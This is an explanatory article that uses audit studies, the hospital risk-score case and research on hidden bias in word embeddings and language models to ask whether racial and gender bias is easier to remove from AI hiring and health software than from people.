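# Is bias easier to remove from AI systems than from people? The evidence from audit studies

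## How audits measure discrimination and what a lasting fix means

People who make hiring decisions often treat equally qualified applicants differently by race or gender, and so do some of the AI systems that employers now use for screening. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2019) argued that this bias is easier to remove from the software than from the people, because engineers can update a program, while efforts to change people's minds have had modest results.

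Checking that claim requires a method of measuring bias that works on both people and software. It also requires deciding what counts as a lasting fix, which is not obvious.

### The correspondence audit

Employment records are a poor guide to discrimination. Black Americans earn less than White Americans and are more often out of work, but employers see far more of an applicant than any survey records, so two workers who look alike to a researcher may have looked different to an employer. Asking employers directly does not help much, because people tend to give answers that make them look good. Researchers use audit studies, a type of field experiment, mainly where these methods fall short, as Gaddis (2017) explains in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*.

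Some audits sent pairs of trained actors, one White and one from a minority, to real job interviews. Critics pointed out that no two people match in everything an employer might notice. The actors also knew the purpose of the study and could nudge an interview towards the result they expected. A correspondence audit avoids both problems by using written applications instead of actors. Researchers send out fictitious applications that are equal except for a signal of race, gender or another trait, and compare the responses.

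In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan took real résumés more than six months old from two job-search websites and removed the names and contact details. They used Boston résumés as templates for Chicago applicants and vice versa, substituting local schools and employers, so that no real job seeker would come across a copy of their own résumé. They sorted the résumés into a better and a weaker pool, then widened the difference by adding details such as honours, certificates or extra computer skills to the better ones.

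The team used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find first names that were far more common among White or among Black babies. Since a name is only useful as a signal if people recognise it, they also asked 30 passers-by in Chicago about each name. They rejected Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black names in the birth records but which many people did not associate with Black applicants. The final list produced applicants such as Emily Walsh, Greg Baker, Lakisha Washington and Jamal Jones.

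Between July 2001 and May 2002, the team answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs, mostly by fax. They typically sent each employer four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, a random draw decided which résumé carried the Black-sounding name. The same résumé therefore went out sometimes under one kind of name and sometimes under the other, so over thousands of applications the two groups differed only in name. Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own voice mailbox number, so the researchers could match every message to an application. They counted an invitation to interview, by phone or e-mail, as a callback.

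Of the 4,870 résumés, those with White-sounding names such as Emily drew callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha 6.45%. The callback gap, meaning one group's rate of positive responses minus the other's, was 3.2 percentage points. White-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks, and having one raised the callback rate as much as roughly eight extra years of experience.

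These are averages over a labour market and are weak evidence about any one employer. In 83% of cases the employer called nobody. About 8.4% of employers favoured the White-sounding applicants and 3.5% the Black-sounding ones, but an employer who phoned only one of the four applicants may have had a reason unrelated to the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan listed other weaknesses. The audit measured callbacks, not job offers or wages. Some employers may not have noticed the names, and many Black applicants do not have a distinctive one. The audit also covered only jobs advertised in newspapers, so it missed hiring through friends and relatives.

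### Why the ratio and the gap can disagree

"Fifty percent more callbacks" and "3.2 points" describe the same result, but the two measures diverge when the overall callback rate changes. If employers call back about 6.5% of applicants with Black-sounding names, a 3.2-point advantage for White-sounding names is a ratio of about 1.5. If they called back 60% and 63.2% instead, the gap would still be 3.2 points, but the ratio would be only about 1.05. For the ratio to stay at 1.5, they would have to call back 90% of applicants with White-sounding names, a gap of 30 points.

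This matters because those who screen applications are not equally choosy. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar audit on fourteen language models, AI systems that produce text in response to text, and recorded callback rates between 13% and 91%. The highest rate came from GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. It called back applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, about two thirds of the gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan had found among employers. The ratio of the two callback rates was only about 1.02, but because the model rejected only about one applicant in ten, the same gap meant that it rejected applicants with Black-sounding names about a quarter more often.

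All of these figures are correct, but the gap in percentage points is the most practical for comparing a decision maker before and after a fix, because the improvement is a simple subtraction and does not depend on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. Readers also need the callback rate to tell whether two points is a lot.

### Telling a gap from chance

A gap can also arise by chance. Researchers auditing language models usually check for this with McNemar's test, which uses matched pairs of applications that are identical except for the signal being tested.

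Take an invented audit with 10,000 matched pairs, each with one White-sounding and one Black-sounding name. In most pairs both applicants get the same answer. Those pairs cannot show which group has the advantage, and the test ignores them. In 300 pairs only the White-sounding applicant gets a callback, and in 200 pairs only the Black-sounding one does. The gap is (300 − 200)/10,000, or 1 percentage point in favour of White-sounding names. If names gave neither group an advantage, each of the 500 split pairs would be like a coin toss, and they should divide roughly 250 to 250. McNemar's statistic expresses how far the actual division is from that. With *b* for the split pairs that favour one group and *c* for those that favour the other:

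χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 99² / 500 = 19.6

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84, the conventional threshold, about one time in twenty. It would produce a value of 19.6 or higher about once in 100,000 tries, so chance is not a plausible explanation here.

The "− 1" in the formula is a continuity correction, a small adjustment for fitting a smooth curve to whole-number counts. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared several versions of the test on samples of up to 100 pairs and advised against the corrected version because it too often misses real differences. With 500 split pairs, the correction hardly matters, as the statistic is 20 without it.

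The number of pairs that split does matter. If 2,550 pairs had favoured White-sounding names and 2,450 Black-sounding ones, the gap would again be 1 point, but the statistic would fall to 1.96, well within the range of luck. Two of the models that Gao and colleagues audited show this contrast. With Google's Gemma-4-31B, only 547 of 24,024 pairs split, but they split 354 to 193 in favour of Black-sounding names, a gap of 0.67 points that chance cannot plausibly explain. With OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, 2,803 pairs split, almost evenly, and there was no detectable gap. Swapping the names therefore changed the outcome about five times as often in the model that looks unbiased. The callback gap doesn't show this because it is a net figure, in which effects in opposite directions cancel out.

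### Putting a language model in the employer's place

To audit a model, Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real job postings and built four matched pairs of candidates for each. They told the model to act as a hiring manager, gave it one posting and one candidate profile, and asked whether the candidate should get a phone screen, allowing only a yes or no. They set the model's "temperature", which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. Because the four pairs for each posting were not fully independent, they also repeated the analysis by resampling whole postings, which did not change the main results.

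Audits of AI models improve on audits of employers in one way, because the two applications can be identical except for the name. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so the four résumés in the 2004 experiment had to differ, and randomisation had to even out the differences. A model that receives each candidate in a separate request has no record of the other. However, a yes from a model in a simulation may not mean the same as a phone call from an employer.

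Researchers can also vary more than a name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one male and one female for each of six racial or ethnic groups, all with the same jobs, schooling and skills. Five models then estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation for each version. The team compared only versions of the same candidate, and repeated a small set of identical prompts to see how much the answers varied on their own.

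An audit measures the effect of everything that differs between the applications, whether or not the researchers intended that difference. In this study, the male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in descriptive wording: a man might be "decisive" where a woman was "empathetic". The male versions got higher salary estimates, but it was unclear which difference was responsible. To find out, the team took 300 résumés and gave male names the female wording and female names the male wording. Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was large enough to detect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptive wording accounted for the rest.

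### Where a fix can enter a model

How developers build a language model helps explain why a fix to it might last or fail. A model consists of a very large number of adjustable values called weights, which are the strengths of the connections in a network loosely inspired by the brain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an algorithm adjusts these weights during training whenever the model makes mistakes. Developers train a model in stages, each starting with the weights from the previous one.

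The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documented the whole training sequence for six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in web pages, computer code, scientific papers and other text. The team's largest model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens at this stage and gained most of its knowledge and general language ability from them. Text written by people also contains their prejudices, which language models can absorb and even amplify, as Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*.

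Post-training follows an intermediate stage on more carefully chosen text, and shapes how the model answers and behaves. The K2 Team used two methods for its largest model. In one, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever succeeded. In the other, the model learns from worked examples totalling about 330 billion tokens, roughly 2% of the pre-training total.

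Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller dataset. It is often done by a customer who wants the model for a particular use, such as ranking nurses for a hospital chain. A prompt, the text that a user or company sends with each task, doesn't change the weights and affects only the answer to that task.

Debiasing here means any deliberate attempt to reduce a decision maker's bias. It can happen at several of these points. A developer can try to reduce bias in post-training, and a customer can try to do so by fine-tuning. The easiest option is an anti-bias prompt, which is an instruction sent with the task not to let race, gender or similar traits affect the decision. For a human recruiter, the nearest equivalents are a training course and a reminder on the desk.

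### Four meanings of "lasting"

Suppose a recruiter takes a course on bias in January and an audit in February finds a smaller gap. Someone who asks whether the improvement will last may want to know any of four things:

- **Over time.** Is the gap still smaller in June, if nobody has given the recruiter a refresher?
- **In a new setting.** The course used résumés for office jobs. Does the improvement carry over when the same recruiter screens engineers, or works under a deadline?
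- **After further learning.** The recruiter goes on picking up habits from colleagues and from past hires. Does the improvement survive that?
- **After replacement.** The recruiter leaves. Does anything remain at the firm?

Each has a counterpart for a language model, but the test of time strongly favors the model, because frozen weights do not change. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states in its documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model's identifier, and that a new version gets a new identifier. A fix in the weights of such a model will still be there months later, and so will any bias that the fix missed. If lasting meant only lasting over time, fixes to software would last better than fixes to people by definition, and no experiment would be needed.

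An anti-bias prompt works only while it is in the request, so the model returns to its earlier behavior once a customer deletes it. But repeating the prompt in every request takes almost no effort, whereas nobody can give a recruiter a refresher course before every résumé.

The other three tests are harder for models. A customer may use a model on longer documents than the ones in the test, or add company policies and job requirements around the résumé. Fine-tuning changes the weights that hold the fix. Replacement is also routine. Anthropic retires older models to make way for new ones because the cost of keeping models available grows with their number. Each new model is trained separately, so an audit of its predecessor is weak evidence about it. Yashwant and colleagues similarly complain that hand-built audits of hiring software are too slow and expensive to repeat every time a company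 retrains its system.

### The share retained

Studies of people and studies of models report their results in different units and start from gaps of different sizes. A simple fraction puts them on a common footing. It is this text's own yardstick and not a standard statistic from the audit literature. Let G₀ be the gap before the fix, G₁ the gap just after it, and Gₜ the gap at some later measurement. Then

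share retained = (G₀ − Gₜ) / (G₀ − G₁)

The denominator is how much the fix first reduced the gap, and the numerator is how much of that reduction remains. If a gap falls from 4 points to 1 and later climbs back to 3, the share retained is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third. A value of 1 means the whole improvement has lasted, 0 means none of it has, and a negative value means the gap is larger than before the fix.

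The share of the improvement retained is unstable when the first improvement is small. If a fix moves a gap from 1.0 to 0.8, a later measurement error of 0.3 points shifts the share by 1.5, which makes the result meaningless. Comparing settings also requires an extra measurement, because the original gap may differ between office workers and engineers. A researcher therefore has to measure the gap among engineers both with and without the fix.

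The share retained also misleads when a gap changes direction. If the 4-point gap in favour of White applicants falls to 1 point after the fix and later becomes a 2-point gap in favour of Black applicants, counted as minus 2, the formula gives (4 + 2)/(4 − 1), or 200%. That looks like a success, although the decision maker is again treating equal applicants unequally. A reversal should therefore be reported separately, with the size of the new gap and the group it favours. Reversals also occur between models. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points, and GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released a year later, favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61.

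## The view that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people

Mullainathan wrote that "changing algorithms is easier than changing people," drawing on his own studies of bias in both. He co-wrote the résumé experiment of 2004, and in 2019 he and three colleagues showed that software used in American hospitals underestimated the needs of Black patients. The bias in the software took far less work to find than the bias in hiring, and once the team had found it, they could build a correction.

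### Finding the bias

He compared the résumé experiment, which ran for months before it yielded any data, to a covert operation. The hospital study was a statistical exercise, which he likened to asking the algorithm about hundreds of thousands of patients, one at a time, and comparing the answers by race.

In his 2019 talk *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, Mullainathan explained why researchers can't test a hiring manager for bias the way they can test an algorithm. A researcher could show the manager Brendan's résumé and ask what she would have done if the name had been Jamal, but she might lie or not know. With an algorithm, the researcher can change the name and run it again.

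*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2019) turned this view into a legal argument. Audit studies show that employers discriminate on average, but a court has to decide whether a particular employer did, and it usually can't find out that employer's reasons. For example, a manager who says she picked the people who seemed like "good workers" could mean almost anything.

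Software leaves more to examine than human decisions do. The paper separates the "screener", which scores each applicant, from the "trainer", the procedure that produces the screener from past cases. Somebody has to choose which past cases the trainer learns from, which outcome it predicts and what information about each applicant it may use. If the finished system selects fewer women, an investigator can check these choices one by one to work out which of them produced the difference, or whether it arose outside the selection process.

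The four authors argue that investigators can examine how a company built an algorithm and experiment on the result, but can do neither with a person. They do not claim that anyone can tell what an algorithm will do just by reading its code, since finding that out requires running it.

### The hospital algorithm

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to predict which patients will need the most care. By industry estimates, such tools are used on about 200 million people in the United States each year.

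*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically flagged patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

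Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also indicated that Black patients were in worse health.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. The problem was what the developer had trained it to predict. The developer wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but insurance records don't measure need, so it used cost as a substitute because sick people generally cost more. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, so the algorithm predicted cost well for both groups.

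Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The paper lists likely reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' own prejudices. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately therefore tends to rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient.

Doctors saw their patients' records as well as the scores, so they could have corrected for this, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

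### How the team corrected it

The best-known result comes from a simulation. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the hospital flagged automatically. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%. The increase shows how large the distortion was, but not how a repaired algorithm would perform, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the score was supposed to predict, which no algorithm could know in advance.

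A more realistic test was to train new algorithms on the hospital's data, again without race, varying only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of those scoring in the top 3% when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

The team then took its findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested replacing the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, while keeping the data, inputs and training process the same. With the new target, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

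This is strong evidence that software is easier to repair, because nobody had to invent a new technique or persuade thousands of doctors to think differently. But the correction made the algorithm less useful to anyone mainly concerned with spending. In the hospital's data, the patients the cost-trained algorithm ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those the illness-trained algorithm ranked highest.

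Mullainathan has proposed other repairs besides changing the target. In an interview for Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, he recommended giving algorithms information about race or gender so that they can detect and undo bias in the data. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students than their later college grades justify, only an algorithm with access to race can learn to adjust for that. He also suggested "fairness knobs", such as selecting the top 5% of male applicants and the top 5% of female applicants separately.

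### What happened to the correction

In his March 2019 talk, Mullainathan said the manufacturer would start rolling out the adjusted algorithm. The study published that October described a rollout only as a goal for a future round of development. By December, Mullainathan could report that his team and the manufacturer had both built a prototype. The researchers had also offered health systems free help building an unbiased replacement, and there were "many takers".

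The study did not name the software's manufacturer, but Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, acknowledged that it made the software. Optum called the findings "misleading" because, it said, hospitals can and should supplement the cost model with their own socio-economic data, according to MarketBeat's *Racial bias in health care software aids whites over blacks* (2019). New York's health and financial regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it, FOX 5 NY reported in *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

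A year after the study, the news site STAT found similar bias in several algorithms at hospitals across the country, according to a summary by the Health Policy Institute of Ohio (2020). Mullainathan and his colleagues went on to work with dozens of insurers, health care providers, technology companies and regulators. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for such organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) reported that retrained algorithms were much fairer and also worked better for everyone. They also wrote that biased algorithms were in use throughout the health care system.

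In February 2024, the study's lead author testified before a US Senate committee. In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), he credited two senators' letters to insurance executives with a great impact, but added that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today". Many developers of cost predictors were still claiming that their products predicted health risks or needs.

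Obermeyer was describing a family of algorithms and did not say whether Optum's was among those still in use. There appears to be no public record that Optum put the corrected version into general use, or that the health systems that accepted the researchers' help kept their new algorithms. The correction reduced the excess from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, but nobody seems to have published the later figure needed to calculate how much of that reduction lasted.

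The case supports a narrower claim than the title of Mullainathan's article. The team quickly repaired the algorithm on a test dataset, and no one has done the same for a labour market. But patients would benefit for long only if companies and hospitals chose to install the repair, and some of them had reasons to prefer an algorithm that predicted cost.

### The conditions its authors attach

Mullainathan did not expect the market to solve this by itself. He called himself cautiously optimistic, provided there was "proper regulation", which he said did not yet exist. Companies would have to store everything that goes into an algorithm, including the data used to build and test it, much as financial firms already keep detailed records. A well-funded regulator with highly trained auditors would examine those records.

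Kleinberg and colleagues warned that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Sunstein (2020) and his co-authors repeated the condition in a later paper, arguing that algorithms could "potentially" make discrimination easier to detect if the law changed.

The hospital study shows why access matters. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, predictions and target, along with data on the patients' later health, a combination they called unusual. Most outsiders who study commercial software have to guess at how it works.

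By 2024, Obermeyer was recommending a lighter arrangement, in which public health programs such as Medicare would pay for an algorithm only if its developer stated exactly what it predicts and its predictions were accurate for every group on independent data. Companies could keep their trade secrets, because buyers would need to look only at the predictions. Developers would also have a financial reason to install a fix, which the stored records alone would not give them.

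### How much carries over to language models

In his talk, Mullainathan limited his argument to decisions that depend on predicting an outcome from a large amount of data, such as whether a defendant will flee before trial. He added that machine learning works only when people can reduce their aims to one measured variable that captures nearly everything they care about. The hospital algorithm failed because cost was the wrong variable, and the team could fix it because a better one was available.

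The first step, asking the software many questions, still works well. Gao and colleagues could put thousands of matched pairs to every model they audited, which no one could do with a recruiter. But such an audit would have missed the bias in the hospital algorithm. Race was not an input, so changing only a patient's race would not have changed the score.

The researchers found the bias by comparing scores with patients' later health. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, make the general point that studies of the effect of race on decisions miss unjustified disparities in decisions that are formally "race-blind". The same could happen in hiring. If a language model marks down every applicant with a career break, and more women than men have one, comparing matched pairs of applicants with identical careers will not reveal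 it. Finding such bias requires information about how well people do the job.

Inspecting the designers' choices is less useful with a language model. When asked about systems that companies constantly retrain, Mullainathan replied that the function changes but the written objective stays fixed. That is true of pre-training, where the objective is to predict the next token, but an investigator can infer almost nothing from that about how the model will judge a nurse's résumé. Post-training adds objectives, most of which have nothing to do with hiring.

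The repair is even harder to apply to language models, because they have no single wrong target to replace. The closest parallel is a résumé-screening algorithm that Amazon abandoned after it was found to be biased against women. As Mullainathan understood the news reports, it predicted what human recruiters would do with a résumé, so it learned to repeat their prejudices. A language model in pre-training similarly learns to predict what people write, and its developer has no unprejudiced set of text to use instead.

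An employer could create a situation similar to the hospital case by fine-tuning a model to predict job performance. The employer would then need a sound measure of performance, and hiring has none as convenient as a count of chronic illnesses. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a cashier's output is hard to define because it could mean accuracy at the till, punctuality, returning customers or total sales. Supervisors' ratings are easy to collect, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that race and gender biases affect them too.

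Separate cut-offs for men and women work with any model that scores applicants, because the employer applies them to the model's scores without changing its weights. They guarantee equal selection rates within the pool, but they can treat equally qualified applicants differently. If the men in a pool are better qualified, the cut-off for men will be higher, and a man may lose out to a woman with an identical résumé. The method also needs a ranking, so it does not work with a model that gives each applicant only a yes or no.

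Finally, the hospital algorithm had one manufacturer, which could have sent the same corrected version to every customer. Kleinberg and colleagues restrict their framework to cases where the training data, the trainer and the screener are all fixed, stored objects. A frozen language model is also fixed, but its customers often cannot see the data it was trained on, and some fine-tune it on data the developer never sees. A developer that removes a hiring gap from its own model cannot be sure that the gap is gone from the fine-tuned versions, and an auditor would have to test each one separately.

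## The view that debiasing hides a language model's bias instead of removing it

Some researchers doubt that closing a callback gap removes a model's bias. A closed gap shows that one signal, usually a name, no longer sways the model's decisions. These researchers think developers tend to fix whatever the usual test measures, while the associations that caused the gap stay in the model and can still affect its behaviour through other cues, such as dialect or the wording of a résumé.

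An auditor can tell a hidden bias from a removed one by changing the cue for race. Suppose a fix closes the gap between applicants named Emily and Lakisha. The auditor then removes the names and signals race in another way, such as membership of a Black professional association. If a gap remains, the fix has only hidden the bias. Otherwise, it has removed the bias as far as these two tests can show. Repeating only the test with names over time can miss a hidden bias, because the share retained on that test could stay at 1 for years.

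### Word vectors that still clustered by gender

The argument is older than today's language models. In the 2010s, language software often relied on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers. A program learns these vectors from large amounts of text, and words that people use in similar contexts get similar vectors. Prejudices in the text affect the vectors too. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that an embedding built from Google News articles completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

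Bolukbasi's team also proposed a repair. They measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector points along the line from "she" to "he":

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

The result is positive for words that lean towards "he", negative for words that lean towards "she", and zero for words that lean neither way. For every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", the team subtracted the part of the vector that lay along this gender direction. If g is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is

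w′ = w − (w · g) g

and w′ · g is exactly zero. By the team's own measure, the bias was gone. Another group later trained an embedding from scratch so that most of the gender information collected in a single coordinate, which users could then drop.

Both methods were "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it", argued Gonen and Goldberg (2019) in *Lipstick on a Pig*. A little arithmetic shows why. The similarity between two words is also a dot product, and it splits into two parts:

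w · v = (w · g)(v · g) + similarity in all other directions

This debiasing method removes only the part of two words' similarity that comes from the gender direction. Suppose, using invented figures, that "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60 and that each scores −0.2 on the gender direction. The method subtracts 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, which leaves 0.56. "Nurse" is now as close to "he" as to "she", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

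To measure how much bias remained, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They used a standard clustering program to sort the repaired vectors into two groups with no information about gender. The groups matched the words' original gender bias 92.5% of the time for the Bolukbasi method and 85.6% for the other method. Random sorting would have scored about 50%, and the unrepaired vectors scored almost 100%.

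They also trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories, on 1,000 biased words and used it to predict the gender leaning of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time with the Bolukbasi vectors and 96.5% with the other debiased vectors, compared with more than 98% for each before debiasing.

This is very strong evidence that the associations survived, since the comparison is between the same kind of vectors with and without the fix. Gonen and Goldberg warned that a program that screens résumés could learn to favour men from stereotyped words alone, even without being given the applicant's gender. They did not build such a program or test whether the associations affected any decision.

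### Judging speakers by their dialect

Five years later, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in language models, and also tested the models' decisions, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the matched guise technique from linguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The team gave language models short texts, such as tweets, in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy".

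The design resembles a correspondence audit but varies dialect instead of names. Some pairs of texts had the same meaning and others did not. Pairs with different meanings are a less rigorous test but a more realistic one, because people who speak different dialects often write about different things. The results were similar for both kinds.

The team tested twelve models, from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4. They compared the adjectives the models linked to each dialect with those Americans had chosen to describe Black people in surveys going back to 1933. In GPT-2 and two other older model families, the adjectives most strongly linked to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", all among the top five in the 1933 survey. Overall, the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any that researchers had recorded in people.

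When the team asked about African Americans directly, the models' descriptions were much more favourable, and those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more positive than any in the human surveys.

Dialect also affected decisions. Every model was less likely to link speakers of African American English to a job when matching writers to occupations, and the jobs it suggested for them tended to carry less prestige. Cook, soldier and guard ranked high for these speakers, while professor, psychologist and economist ranked low. In hypothetical criminal trials, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% of cases with standard English.

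GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both post-trained with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. The models' strongest associations with African Americans were all positive when the question named the group, and all negative when only the dialect indicated it. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that feedback training had widened this gap by improving the models' answers about the named group while leaving the dialect associations unchanged.

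Raters can see an insulting description of Black people and object to it. To notice that a model was steering one writer towards a job as a cook, they would have to compare its answers to two versions of the same tweet. Feedback would therefore plausibly improve only the direct answers. However, models with and without this training also differ in size and training data, so comparing them isolates the effect of the training less well than Gonen and Goldberg's comparison does.

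The team used Appalachian English and texts containing random errors to check whether the models were reacting to informal or unusual English and not to race. Neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard writing accounted for the results. Few people write a résumé in dialect, so in hiring the finding matters more for software that analyses applicants' social media posts or interview transcripts. Hofmann and colleagues point out that human listeners have the same prejudice. In earlier experiments, landlords turned away callers who sounded Black.

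### Passing the explicit tests

A model can also pass standard tests of bias and still show bias in response to ordinary names, which are a more common cue than dialect. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues first gave GPT-4 three established tests of bias, and it showed none. They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair groups with good and bad words, on the theory that people who react quickly have little time to correct their answers out of politeness.

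A model has no comparable reaction time, so the team used word choices instead. They gave the model a list of words and two names that signalled different groups, and asked it to assign one of the names to each word. A model with no stereotype about gender and work would give the male name about as many office words as household words. The team tested eight models on 21 stereotypes involving race, gender, religion and health. They found bias throughout, although developers had trained all eight models to avoid it.

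"Implicit" here describes the test. The team said they were not attributing an unconscious mind to the models, and they did not use the psychology of human bias to explain how the models produced their answers.

They also asked the models to make decisions about pairs of people. GPT-4, for example, was more likely to recommend people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and people with White-sounding names for supervisory jobs. The models' word choices were a better predictor of their decisions than older measures based on embeddings. The word test is therefore a useful warning sign, although a correlation does not prove that the associations caused the decisions.

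The form of the question probably matters a lot. Bai and colleagues put both people in the same request because psychological research suggests that comparisons reveal bias that separate ratings miss. A model that leans very slightly towards one of two equal candidates may approve both when it assesses them separately, yet pick the same one every time it compares them. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants should therefore not assume that a small gap in a one-at-a-time audit, such as the one by Gao and colleagues, will stay small in the ranking.

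### An average near zero

An audit can also miss bias because of how the researchers add up the results. *Automating inequality?*, a study published in PNAS in November 2026, had six models write résumés and then score them. The models included GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both of which now have successors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers generated 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, or 60 for each combination of model and occupation, and randomly assigned the applicant's gender in the instructions.

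The résumés for women put more weight on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender and trained a classifier on what remained. It identified the intended gender 81% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. An employer who hides applicants' names from a screening model therefore leaves much of the information about gender in place, at least if a model wrote the résumés. The 81% figure doesn't apply to résumés that people write themselves.

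The gap between men's and women's scores averaged close to zero across all occupations because opposite gaps cancelled out. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. These figures come from Antipov's *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab. The split pairs in Gao and colleagues' audit of GPT-oss-120b cancelled out in much the same way.

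In a simulated hiring round, a 2.7% difference in scores lowered women's chances of making the shortlist in the most male-dominated occupations by 4.8 percentage points. Cut-offs can magnify small differences. If 50 applicants in every 1,000 score just above the cut-off, a small deduction is enough to push all 50, or 5% of the pool, below it.

The same résumé could get a different score when the researchers changed only the stated gender, and the gendered descriptions had a separate effect. Keita and colleagues had found a similar mix of effects in salary estimates. Telling the models to be neutral changed little, and other researchers have examined this weakness of anti-bias prompts in more detail. Telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos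 de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). He also noted that an AI can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation.

This is good evidence that an average can conceal bias, but weaker evidence that debiasing concealed it. A model that had absorbed the stereotype that men suit some jobs and women others would produce the same cancelling gaps without any debiasing. Debiasing may still have played a part. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the research, reported that models discriminated against women, especially in male-dominated occupations. If developers had since tried to reduce the overall gap without addressing the stereotypes, the average would have moved towards zero while the gaps by occupation remained. But the two versions tested different models, and the change in results may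 have other causes.

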